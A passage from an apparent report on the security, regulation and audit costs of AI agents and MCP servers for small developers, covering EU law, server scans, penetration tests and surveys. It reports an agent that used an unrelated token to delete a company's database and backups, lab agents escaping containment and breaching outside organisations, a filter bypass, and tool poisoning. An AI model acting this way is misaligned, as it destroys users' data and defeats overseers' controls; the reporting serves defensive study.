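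Compliance doesn't guarantee a defence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time. Many US states also restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses between parties to a contract, so a shop that lost $180 would more likely rely on its agreement with the seller.

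Insurers introduce security standards through their application forms, and an applicant who gives a wrong answer about a safeguard may lose cover when it is needed. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity. A small developer should therefore treat its answers on an insurance form as promises.

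Unpaid maintainers are largely free of these pressures because they have no sales to lose and open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty. A company that uses their code may still send them a questionnaire, but they can decline to fill it in.

### The cost of proof

Securing an agent and proving that it is secure are separate expenses. One person can write the refund agent's date check in an afternoon. But if a customer wants independent evidence that the check exists and that the seller follows a controlled process when changing it, the seller has to buy that evidence.

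US business customers often request a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so a new product cannot get one immediately. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a follow-up audit each year.

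Neither scheme has an official price. The accountants' institute lets accounting firms set their own fees, and ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. Most published price ranges come from auditors and compliance software vendors, who use them to attract customers. That makes the ranges a poor guide to what a small developer would pay. Certification specific to agents has a similar problem, since one such scheme, AIUC-1, comes from a company that also offers insurance for agents.

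Whatever an audit's exact price, a fixed fee is a larger share of revenue for a smaller business. A $20,000 audit would cost 20% of revenue for a business with sales of $100,000, 2% for one with sales of $1 million, and 0.02% for one with sales of $100 million. If the smallest business keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for its model, hosting and other expenses, the audit would use up two-thirds of its owner's income for the year. These figures exclude the time the owner spends collecting evidence for the auditor.

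The comparison is exaggerated in one respect, because a company with $100 million in sales has more systems to examine and would pay more than $20,000. The best official figures on how much more come from the defence scheme that ACT cited.

### The precedent of US defence suppliers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires companies that handle certain government information to show that they protect it. Level 1 covers basic contract information and has 15 requirements, and suppliers assess their own compliance. Level 2 covers more sensitive material and has 110 requirements from another NIST publication, SP 800-171. Some Level 2 suppliers may assess themselves, while others need an accredited outside assessor. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive programmes.

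The US Department of Defense estimated assessment costs in its October 2024 programme rule. The Level 1 figures cover one year, and the Level 2 figures cover a three-year cycle that includes annual confirmations.

| Assessment | Small supplier | Larger supplier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Level 1, self-assessment | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, outside assessor | $104,670 | $117,768 |

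A small supplier's estimated bill for the outside assessment is $104,670, or 89% of a larger supplier's. At Level 1 the small supplier would pay more than the larger one, partly because the department assumed that small companies would rely on outside IT help. These estimates support ACT's argument about fixed costs better than anything in its own filing. Spread evenly over three years, the outside assessment would cost about $35,000 a year, more than a third of revenue for a business with sales of $100,000.

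The figures are official assumptions, and actual bills may differ. They exclude the cost of implementing most of the safeguards, because the department reasoned that earlier contracts already required them. A supplier that had neglected those requirements would pay considerably more. A six-person team with one simple system might pay less, because "small" in US government contracting can mean a company with hundreds of employees. The estimates show that cost falls much more slowly than company size, but they don't show what the smallest developers would pay.

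Small suppliers face difficulties besides price. According to ACT's summary of the Reuters report, from February 2026, a shortage of assessors and uncertainty about the rules had led some to reconsider or leave defence work. Developers could also have to queue for an agent certificate if large buyers began to demand one before enough auditors knew how to test agents.

ACT wants duties to depend on an agent's authority, which is a measure of risk. This would spare developers of low-risk products, but it would not lower the fixed cost for a small developer whose product is risky. CMMC already bases its requirements on risk, measured by the sensitivity of the information, and its cost is still a heavy burden on small suppliers. A five-person workshop that receives a sensitive drawing must meet the same 110 requirements as a large manufacturer.

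### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law imposes some security duties whether or not a customer asks for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers software and connected devices that a business supplies on the EU market, wherever the business is located. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The act puts most duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. Manufacturers must assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure defaults, keep a record of its software components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. That period is at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Supporting a product for that long may be the act's heaviest duty for a solo seller, who must maintain it even if it earns little.

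Proving compliance costs less, because for most products the manufacturer can assess the product, prepare the technical documentation and declare compliance without an outside auditor. The EU can also recognise particular standards, and a product that follows a recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a developer who departs from it has to explain why another method is good enough, which is harder for someone without security expertise.

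Whether the act covers the refund agent depends on how the seller delivers it. A service that shops use only through a web browser generally falls outside the act. If the seller gives shops a plug-in to install, the plug-in is a product. The seller's server can count as part of that product if the plug-in cannot work without it. A paid MCP server that customers download is also a product.

Small companies must meet the same security requirements as larger ones, but they get limited relief in other areas. Micro and small enterprises can use simplified technical documentation, and outside assessors must consider their needs when setting fees. Most of the developers discussed here fit the EU's definition of a microenterprise, which is a business with fewer than ten staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

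Under the act's reporting rules, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Micro and small enterprises must meet both deadlines, but they face no fine for missing the first. Both periods begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so a solo seller does not have to monitor the product continuously. Other breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although authorities must consider the company's size when setting the amount.

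Open-source developers get much more relief, because the act does not apply to free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity. Maintainers can accept donations without seeking a profit and remain exempt, but they can count as manufacturers if they charge for the software or charge more for technical support than it costs them to provide. A maintainer who wants to earn a living from an MCP server should therefore check the rules before selling support.

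The act creates a category between the volunteer and the manufacturer, called the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. It must adopt a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but it cannot be fined. An individual maintainer cannot be a steward, and so does not take on these duties just because a project becomes popular.

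The act moves much of the responsibility to companies that build open-source code into their products. They must examine the components they use, report any vulnerability they find to the maintainer and share any fix they have written. If they comply, the maintainer gets help from businesses that profit from the code.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a narrower effect on agent security because its cybersecurity requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems, a category that depends chiefly on the system's purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, even if one person built it, while an agent that handles retail refunds is not. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

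The refund seller does have a transparency duty. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A sentence at the foot of each email would normally be enough. The seller can add this notice without help and at almost no cost, but it does not prevent prompt injection.

The AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies than the Cyber Resilience Act does. The maximum for breaching most duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A business with turnover of €100,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €3,000 for such a breach. The act also lets small companies simplify their technical documentation and gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes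 for testing AI systems. However, a small developer of a recruitment agent must still make it secure.

Open-source AI systems are exempt from the AI Act unless they are high-risk, have a prohibited use or fall under the transparency rules. The GDPR still applies alongside both EU acts, and its duty to protect personal data has no exception for small businesses.

### Size or authority as the basis for duties

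Legal duties can depend on the developer's size or on the agent's authority. Size is easy to establish from payroll and accounts, and it tracks what a developer can afford, but it is a poor guide to potential harm. If each of the refund seller's forty shops allows $1,000 in refunds a day, an attacker who took over the whole service could cost the shops a total of $40,000 a day, however many people the seller employs. An exemption for small developers would also make their products harder to sell, because a careful buyer would have to assume that an exempt product lacked the usual protections.

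ACT prefers authority, meaning what an agent can do, which credentials and tools it holds, and how closely its environment limits it. Some larger companies also support this approach. Wallsten and Lam report that ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta want more human oversight when more is at stake. Docusign's example is an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking.

Another advantage of basing duties on an agent's authority is that the developer can reduce that authority. The refund seller cannot easily hire a security team but can lower the refund ceiling, remove a tool or send exceptions to the shop's owner. Each change would make the agent safer and, under a rule based on authority, lighten the seller's duties. A rule based on company size gives no such incentive and might discourage a company from hiring a tenth employee who could have reviewed the code.

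Authority is harder to measure. Permission to send email is riskier when the agent can also read confidential files, and the deployer may connect new accounts after the developer has finished the assessment. Authority also adds up across installations. Each of the forty shops sees a limit of $1,000, but the seller's server stores the credentials for all of them. A workable rule would have to count the credentials that one break-in could expose, as well as the powers of a single agent.

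An agent's safeguards should depend on its authority, and the amount of proof required should depend on the developer's size. An agent that moves money would need a spending limit in code whether one person or a thousand built it. A solo seller could demonstrate the limit with a short self-assessment and a test that the customer can repeat, while a large vendor would pay for an independent audit. EU law already partly follows this approach, keeping security requirements the same for all firms but easing documentation and fines for small ones. However, self-assessment catches fewer mistakes. For agents with very high authority, such as one that can move a hospital's funds, an outside review may be necessary whatever the developer's size. In that case, small developers will stay out of the market unless somebody else helps pay for the review.

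Basing duties on either size or authority works poorly for a single maintainer whose code has many users. Suppose one volunteer publishes a free MCP server that connects agents to email, and 50,000 people install it. The maintainer would owe almost nothing under a rule based on size. It's unclear what a rule based on authority would require, because the maintainer holds none of the users' credentials and doesn't know what their agents may do. Yet an attacker who stole the maintainer's publishing account could send a malicious update to every user who installs new versions automatically.

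Having many users is a good reason to protect the code, but not to make the volunteer maintainer pay for it. Some duties involve things the maintainer controls, such as securing the publishing account with a strong login and making read-only access the server's default. Others, such as round-the-clock response or a yearly audit, would cost money that the project doesn't earn, and a maintainer who faced them could stop publishing. The Cyber Resilience Act sensibly assigns the larger duties to companies that sell products containing the code. That leaves out people who download the server directly and run it themselves, since they aren't getting it from a manufacturer.

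## Measurements, penetration tests and incidents

Most published measurements of agent security cover MCP servers, because researchers can find these servers on the internet or download their code. Outsiders cannot examine the refund seller's harness or spending limits in the same way. The measurements are therefore better evidence about the tools agents connect to than about complete agents.

### Live tests of internet-facing servers

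For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent security researcher, searched the public internet for MCP servers and tested them for faults. The search drew on eleven sources, including package registries, code-hosting sites and internet scanners, and collected up to 4,110 candidate addresses per run. Padilla counted a candidate as a confirmed server only if it answered MCP's opening message correctly. Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 found 640 different servers, and Padilla fully audited 414 of them. The other 226 had gone offline, gave unusable replies or rejected every test.

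Of the 414 audited servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth authentication. A server without OAuth can still require a fixed key, so Padilla's occasional description of these servers as "unauthenticated" is too strong. Only one run included a count of servers that required no credential at all, which was 106 of 464 (23%). Some of the fixed keys were empty or easy to guess, so the share of servers open in practice was probably higher.

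Padilla also counted 687 tool instances that offered shell execution without access controls. A shell runs operating-system commands, so a stranger who can use one may be able to read files, steal credentials or delete data on the machine. One server can offer several such tools, so the count doesn't show what percentage of the 640 confirmed servers had one. The count is also based largely on the tools' names and descriptions. The number of servers that Padilla rated critical is a better guide. The paper equates that rating with unauthenticated shell execution, and 41 of the 464 servers (9%) in the largest run received it.

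Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers in a second run about 72 hours later, on 24 July. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. The figure can't establish that, because servers also disappear when an owner closes a laptop or a hosting platform deletes a temporary preview. Only 9 of the 41 critical servers were gone after three days, compared with 184 of the other 423. If that pattern holds in larger samples, attackers have more time to find the most dangerous servers than the rest.

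After checking the results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to maintainers and had published 19 of them when the paper appeared. The automated tests had flagged many more possible faults, but nobody has measured how many of those are real. Padilla describes three published cases and traces them all to weak input checks. Two of them had fixes that one programmer can make. In one, a document-search tool was open to SQL injection, and the maintainer released a patch. In the other, a tool would fetch any web address, including addresses inside the hosting company's network, until somebody limited it to an approved list.

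*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, similarly concludes that their weaknesses are "mundane" and their instability is structural. The first finding is fairly good news for small developers, since mundane faults usually have known fixes.

### Authentication on 7,973 servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered many more servers but looked only at how they check who is connecting. The team searched two databases of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidates and kept the 7,973 that responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of these and found only one that was not a real MCP server.

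The study found no authentication on 3,233 servers (40.55%), fixed tokens or keys on 2,312 (29%) and OAuth on 2,428 (30.45%). The first two groups total 69.55%, which can be compared with Padilla's 91.8%.

| Measure | Padilla | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Servers without OAuth | 380 of 414 (92%) | 5,545 of 7,973 (70%) |
| Servers that asked for no credential | 106 of 464 (23%) | 3,233 of 7,973 (41%) |

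Padilla's way of confirming servers probably explains much of the gap in the first row. A server with OAuth normally refuses the first request from an unknown client and replies with login instructions. Padilla excluded servers that refused the opening message from the audit, so many servers with working OAuth could not be among the 414. The 70% figure is a better estimate for servers on the public internet.

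The gap in the second row is harder to explain. The two studies used different sources and dates, and they may also have used different criteria. A server can let anyone list its tools but require a key to run them. Padilla counted only servers whose tools anyone could run without a key.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations that appeared to hold no sensitive data. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. The company had meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. A single person could have prevented this by requiring a key or keeping the server off the public internet.

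Having OAuth does not make a server secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, with 325 flaws in total. Two of these flaws were especially common:

- In 114 servers, any program could register itself and choose the address that would receive users' login codes. An attacker could use this to collect a code and take over a user's session.
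- In 81 servers, a program could skip or weaken PKCE, a check that ties a login code to the program that requested it.

The 119 servers are a small and unusual part of the 2,428 that had OAuth. Zhou and colleagues kept only servers that advertised automatic registration, because they could not test the others at scale, so every server in the sample had the feature behind the most common flaw. They also had to drop 316 servers because strict company access controls blocked them, and those servers may well have been better protected. The result shows that faulty OAuth is common among servers with open registration, but it can't be applied to all OAuth servers.

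The flaws are not limited to small developers. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. They also suspect that many developers turn on automatic registration because ready-made OAuth software includes it, then fail to restrict it. A developer who buys a login service would still have to check that setting.

How much of this a small developer needs depends on who uses the server. A maintainer who runs a private server for one person can protect it with a long random key and replace the key if it leaks. The refund seller's customers have to connect their own accounts, but fixed keys give a shop's owner no standard way to log in and grant limited access. The seller would therefore need OAuth, and should probably buy it instead of writing it.

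### Scans of source code

Researchers can also search a server's published code for faults without contacting a running copy. This method covers many volunteer projects, but it cannot show whether anyone uses the code or has added protection around it.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. Their summary reports general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent that reads it. Neither percentage refers to all 1,899 servers. The researchers first removed projects with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, which left 583. A standard code scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 of those (7.2%).

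Testing for tool poisoning took more work because the researchers had to install each server and give it working credentials. They chose 83 servers at random but could scan only 73, so the 5.5% represents four servers. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 13%.

The most common general fault was an exposed credential, which the scanner found in 3.6% of the 583 projects. Developers had published what looked like working keys for OpenAI, Google and GitHub services in their code or settings files. A maintainer can avoid this without help by keeping keys out of the project and running a free scanner before each release. About 42% of the projects already built or tested their code automatically, and they could easily add a search for leaked keys to that process.

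Scanners miss some design faults that a person would notice. While setting up servers by hand, Hasan and colleagues found a note-taking server that required access to the user's entire disk, and another that approved sensitive operations automatically. The MCP scanner flagged neither because it analyzed only the tools' descriptions, not their code. A maintainer who lists what each tool needs to access would be more likely to catch such faults.

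A later study, *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), ran several code analysers on 222 Python projects and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). This rate is far higher than the 7.2% reported by Hasan and colleagues, but the studies used different methods, so the gap does not show that MCP code got worse within a year. Hasan and colleagues relied on one general scanner, while Kumar and colleagues combined several tools and counted any finding that matched a recognised class of weakness. Such a finding may be harmless in practice, for instance if no outsider can reach the faulty line.

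Automated scans can report many vulnerabilities that a second check rejects. In *Hunt Them All*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, an AI agent searched the code of about 19,000 MCP servers and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. Another agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining findings to a different company's model, which accepted only 438, or 19%. That model could also have rejected some real faults, so 19% is not an exact measure of accuracy.

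A company can assign somebody to sort these false alarms from real problems, but a volunteer working alone on 50 warnings may give up after the first ten turn out to be harmless. It makes sense to start with the findings that are quick to confirm, such as a published key or a server that accepts commands from strangers.

### How disclosure selects for severity

In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for entries related to MCP up to February 2026. The search returned 119 records, many of them irrelevant because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip design, industrial control and other fields. After removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete entries, they had 24 validated vulnerabilities. Fourteen were critical and seven were high in severity, together 87.5% of the total.

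This percentage covers only catalogued faults, and severe faults are more likely to be catalogued. A researcher who discovers a way to take over other people's machines has good reason to request a CVE entry, while a maintainer who notices a minor fault may just fix it in the next release. Suppose MCP software contained 100 severe faults and 900 minor ones, and people reported 60 of the severe faults but only 9 of the minor ones. Severe faults would then make up 87% of the catalogue but only 10% of all faults. He and colleagues warn that their sample is small and depends on disclosure.

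A search of the catalogue can miss faults that are recorded elsewhere. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 35 relevant vulnerabilities in open-source servers through a similar search. Checking security notices and problem reports in 100 projects then raised the total to 53.

In 18 of the dataset's 24 cases, software passed outside input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly. Four cases involved weak access control, and three came from gaps in the protocol, with some overlap between the groups. Most of the faults in servers were ordinary programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit without fooling a language model, so a developer who studied only prompt injection would overlook them.

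### What the scans reveal about developer size

None of these studies compares vulnerability rates by number of maintainers or employees. Hasan and colleagues come closest, dividing their 583 projects into three groups: 61 "official" servers that organisations maintained for their own platforms, 184 "community" servers that independent contributors maintained, and 338 that the researchers found by searching GitHub. The general scanner found vulnerabilities in none of the official servers and in 42 of the other 522 projects (8%).

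That difference is unlikely to be chance. If the 42 affected projects had been spread at random among the 583, the official group would have contained none of them less than 1% of the time. But the difference is weak evidence about developer size, because the groups are based on who maintains a server and how the researchers found it. One of the five projects with the most vulnerabilities was outside the official group even though it belongs to Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies. A two-person start-up's server could also count as official if it connected to the start-up's own product.

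The median server in the same study had two contributors and fewer than a thousand lines of code, so most of the 583 probably came from small developers. The scanner found nothing in the great majority of them, but a clean scan is only modest reassurance because the results depend so much on the scanner.

Large companies also make ordinary mistakes in this kind of software. Three of the critical entries that He and colleagues collected concerned Anthropic's server for Git, a widely used system for tracking changes to code. Two of them involved unchecked commands and a faulty limit on which folders the server could reach. Anthropic, which created MCP, fixed both in a December 2025 release.

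A developer's size may matter more after somebody reports a fault. Padilla found that most of the people who received reports were individual developers, and many had no security contact or process for handling reports. Some acknowledged the report and fixed the fault within 24 hours, others didn't answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running in public. These are preliminary impressions, and Padilla doesn't count how many developers responded in each way. A volunteer can at least publish a contact address and mark an abandoned project as unmaintained, each in a few minutes.

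### Penetration tests on two commercial agents

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Eykholt and colleagues published two in 2026, both of proprietary products, which the researchers expected to have stricter coding standards and security reviews than open-source agents. One product was the GitHub coding assistant with the hidden-text problem described earlier, and the other was a platform where customers could design their own chatbot agents, with tools that included a code interpreter. The tests took place in 2025, so the products may have improved since.

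The coding assistant could run commands, and its developers had tried to make this safe with a list of approved commands and forbidden options. The filter compared text against fixed patterns, but some approved commands have little-known features that can run other programs. After getting past the filter, the testers found that the surrounding environment was so poorly isolated that it could connect to outside machines and reach stored copies of other customers' code.

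The developers of the agent-design platform deliberately placed few restrictions on customers' code because they assumed customers would add safeguards before using an agent for real work. The model flagged one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature could run a custom tool without involving the model at all, so training the model better would not have closed that route. The environment also contained internal certificates and service addresses, placed no limits on outgoing connections and kept data from one session to the next.

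Both products had weak isolation and open network access. These are ordinary server setup faults, as are leftover secrets and shared storage. The language model added a way for an outsider to reach these faults through text, and the ability to write new code after reaching them. A secure environment would have greatly reduced what an attacker gained from prompt injection.

When the researchers asked what protections were in place, the coding assistant's team said that users who tagged an issue were "consenting to any and all actions" by the agent. The developers had also trusted a cloud environment that had safely hosted ordinary applications, which run only the code their developers wrote. These agents, however, could generate code in response to a stranger's message. A solo developer would make the same mistake by running a coding agent on the same server as a website and its customer database.

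One person could avoid most of these faults by renting a sandbox, deleting it after each job, keeping secrets out of it and allowing only the network connections the job needs. Building an isolated environment from scratch is much harder. The refund seller doesn't need to do either if the agent has no tool for running code.

Two products are too few to estimate how common such faults are, and neither came from a small developer. But they show that developers can overlook basic isolation even when they follow a formal development process.

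### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car-rental businesses. In a published account, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It searched for another way to proceed, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

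Crane had created the token to manage domain names, but it also permitted deletion. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so a single request deleted the data and its backups in about nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data, but its customers had little reason to expect that it would.

No attacker was involved, so a defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. The most important missing control was a backup held by another provider, under a credential the agent could not reach. One person can set this up cheaply, and it also protects against human mistakes. One person can also keep production tokens out of any folder a coding agent can search, although it's easy to forget a token created months earlier.

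Other missing controls depended on Railway. Crane could not give the token narrower permissions than Railway offered, and only Railway could add a waiting period before permanent deletion. Before connecting an agent to any outside service, a small developer should find out what the narrowest available credential allows.

Crane blamed his suppliers for much of the damage and had an obvious interest in doing so. Keeping a separate backup makes sense regardless of who was at fault.

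### The security record of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on a user's computer, where it can read messages, browse the web and run commands. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025, and by early 2026 it had a huge following and many volunteer contributors. Its security problems came from its code, the way people installed it and the add-ons they downloaded.

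The best-known fault in the code, CVE-2026-25253, was in the page from which users control the agent. A malicious link could make the page send the user's access token to an attacker, who could then control the agent. The page lacked a confirmation step before connecting to an unfamiliar address. One programmer could have added that step, and the project released a fix at the end of January 2026.

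Internet scans that winter also found tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach. A maintainer can make the agent accept only local connections by default and warn anyone who changes the setting, but can't correct a bad configuration on a user's machine.

The add-ons, called skills, were the hardest problem for a small team. Almost anyone could publish one on the project's marketplace, and the project did not check skills before publication. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined, or about 12%, were malicious. At ten minutes each, one person would need about twelve working weeks to read 2,857 skills, and new ones would keep arriving. The project instead began to scan uploads with VirusTotal, a shared malware-checking service. A volunteer project can manage automated scanning, but it will miss some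 harmful skills, especially those whose instructions are in plain language.

### Containment failures at large laboratories

Laboratories with more resources than small developers have also failed to contain their agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. These laboratories were testing or training highly capable agents on difficult tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would misbehave. Small developers can also often remove an agent's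 ability to run code, which greatly reduces the containment it needs, whereas a laboratory measuring hacking skills has to leave that ability in place.

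## Surveys and interviews with developers

Exposed keys and missing backups are usually cheap to fix, yet faults like these keep turning up. A developer may not know about the fix, may lack the time or money to apply it, or may have little reason to bother. Each explanation calls for a different kind of help. For example, a guide can explain the fix, but it can't give a solo seller the time to apply it.

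### Who took part

Three recent studies cover people who use AI to write software. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed users of coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked a similar group how they respond when an agent requests permission to act (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed engineers about security and then watched them code with an AI assistant (*From Preventive to Reactive*, 2026).

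In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) questioned people who build agents for software engineering. In *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?*, Asgari, Panichella and colleagues (2025) analysed agent developers' online posts.

| Study | Group | Sample | Recruitment | Small teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Users | 203 surveyed | LinkedIn, referrals and Prolific, a paid survey site | 32.5% answered as freelance or independent developers |
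| Salerno and colleagues | Users | 18 interviewed, 115 surveyed | Professional contacts, Reddit and social media | 1 of the 18 worked at a firm of up to 50 people; no data for the survey |
| Bappy and colleagues | Users | 15 interviewed, 14 of them observed | Referrals and selective invitations | No data |
| Lyu and colleagues | Builders | 20 interviewed, 80 surveyed | Contacts, conferences, LinkedIn and referrals; Prolific for most of the survey | 1 of the 20 worked at a start-up; no data for the survey |
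| Asgari and colleagues | Builders | 3,191 questions and 64,098 problem reports | Public posts on Stack Overflow and GitHub | No data |

The freelancers in the first row are the largest group likely to include small developers, but Wu and colleagues report no separate results for them. A freelancer may also work on a large client's team and follow the client's security rules. All participants were volunteers, so they may be more interested in agents than other developers are.

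Users and builders make different decisions. A user approves or rejects one action at a time on their own machine, while a builder chooses limits that apply to every customer. The refund seller does both, using a coding agent to write the refund agent and then deciding what the refund agent may do in forty shops. Most of the evidence is about users.

### Awareness and careful approval

Coding agents often ask for permission to run a command or open a file. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 203 respondents, 130 (64%) often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%).

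Of the 201 respondents who answered the question, 147 (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Between 62% and 68% were very or extremely concerned about each of the main risks, which included leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands.

Of the 147 respondents who knew of an incident or worrying practice, 103 (70%) often approved actions without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 (43%) who reported no incident or concern. The first group was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to do so. The odds ratio is higher, at about 3, because it compares odds of about 2.3 to 1 with odds of about 0.8 to 1.

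Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the odds ratio while holding constant how often and how long people had used agents, and their recruitment channel. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76. The 95% confidence interval was 1.32 to 5.78, so the link could be fairly weak or very strong.

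The regression can't show that awareness makes people careless. The survey was conducted only once, so the careless approvals may have come first and caused the incidents people knew about. The awareness question also counted practices such as hard-coding secrets, which a regular user could discover in their own agent's work. The model left out workload and type of task, either of which could affect both awareness and careless approvals.

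Approving an action without close review may be reasonable in a sandbox that contains no secrets, or for a command the developer has seen many times. Fifty-seven percent of respondents reported watching the agent as it works and interrupting it when necessary, and some of them may pay less attention to approval requests for that reason.

These objections don't change the finding that seven in ten people who knew of a problem still often approved actions without looking closely. Knowing was not enough to make them check, though the survey can't establish whether they would have been even less careful if they hadn't known.

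Respondents who were more concerned were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before giving text to an agent. But Wu and colleagues found no significant link between concern and the use of safeguards. Only 41 of the 203 respondents (20%) logged or audited what their agents did, although a person can set up logging without help.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving an action requires predicting its effect, often in the middle of other work, rather than reading code that already exists. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so through a request to the hosting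 provider, which a review of the company's code would not have caught.

### Fatigue and deadlines

Salerno and colleagues offer better evidence on why people stop checking. Of the 107 people who answered their questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% had become less careful over time and 21% approved requests by default. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code. Another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

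These people report a lack of time more than a lack of knowledge. They could tell risky requests from routine ones, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. They seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which works only if the dangerous request looks different from the others. The PocketOS agent used a token that its owner had created to manage domain names, so even a careful person might not have recognised the danger.

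The only interviewee from a firm of up to 50 people was among the more careful. This developer read and approved requests by hand, relied on backups, and had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. But the developer also found the checking "exhausting" and believed that an agent had found a way around several refusals. One interview is little evidence about small firms in general, though it suggests that warnings can influence some people.

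A shop owner who approves the refund agent's exceptions can tire of requests in the same way, which is another reason to handle the routine cases in code.

### Security knowledge during coding

Bappy and colleagues observed developers at work as well as asking them about their views and habits. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional engineers about security. In the same session, 14 of them completed a coding task with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, following instructions that did not mention security. They could add a feature that updates a user's profile, start a new project, or repair an upload function that mixed up different users' files.

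Bappy and colleagues report that none of the 14 included a security requirement in their first request to the assistant, although one passage of the paper gives the number as 12. Some had just explained the relevant weaknesses in the interview, which should have made security easier to remember.

Only two participants found security problems that were not mentioned in the task. One noticed that the profile feature accepted a user number from the request without checking it, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different number. The other finished the task and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant then identified the risk of attackers overloading the service, which the engineer had not considered.

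Experience did not predict who would find a problem, but 14 people are too few to rule out an effect. Knowledge clearly helped the first engineer, who recognised a specific fault in the code despite having only about two years' experience. The second succeeded through a habit anyone can copy. General awareness that AI-written code may be insecure did not help the other twelve in the same way.

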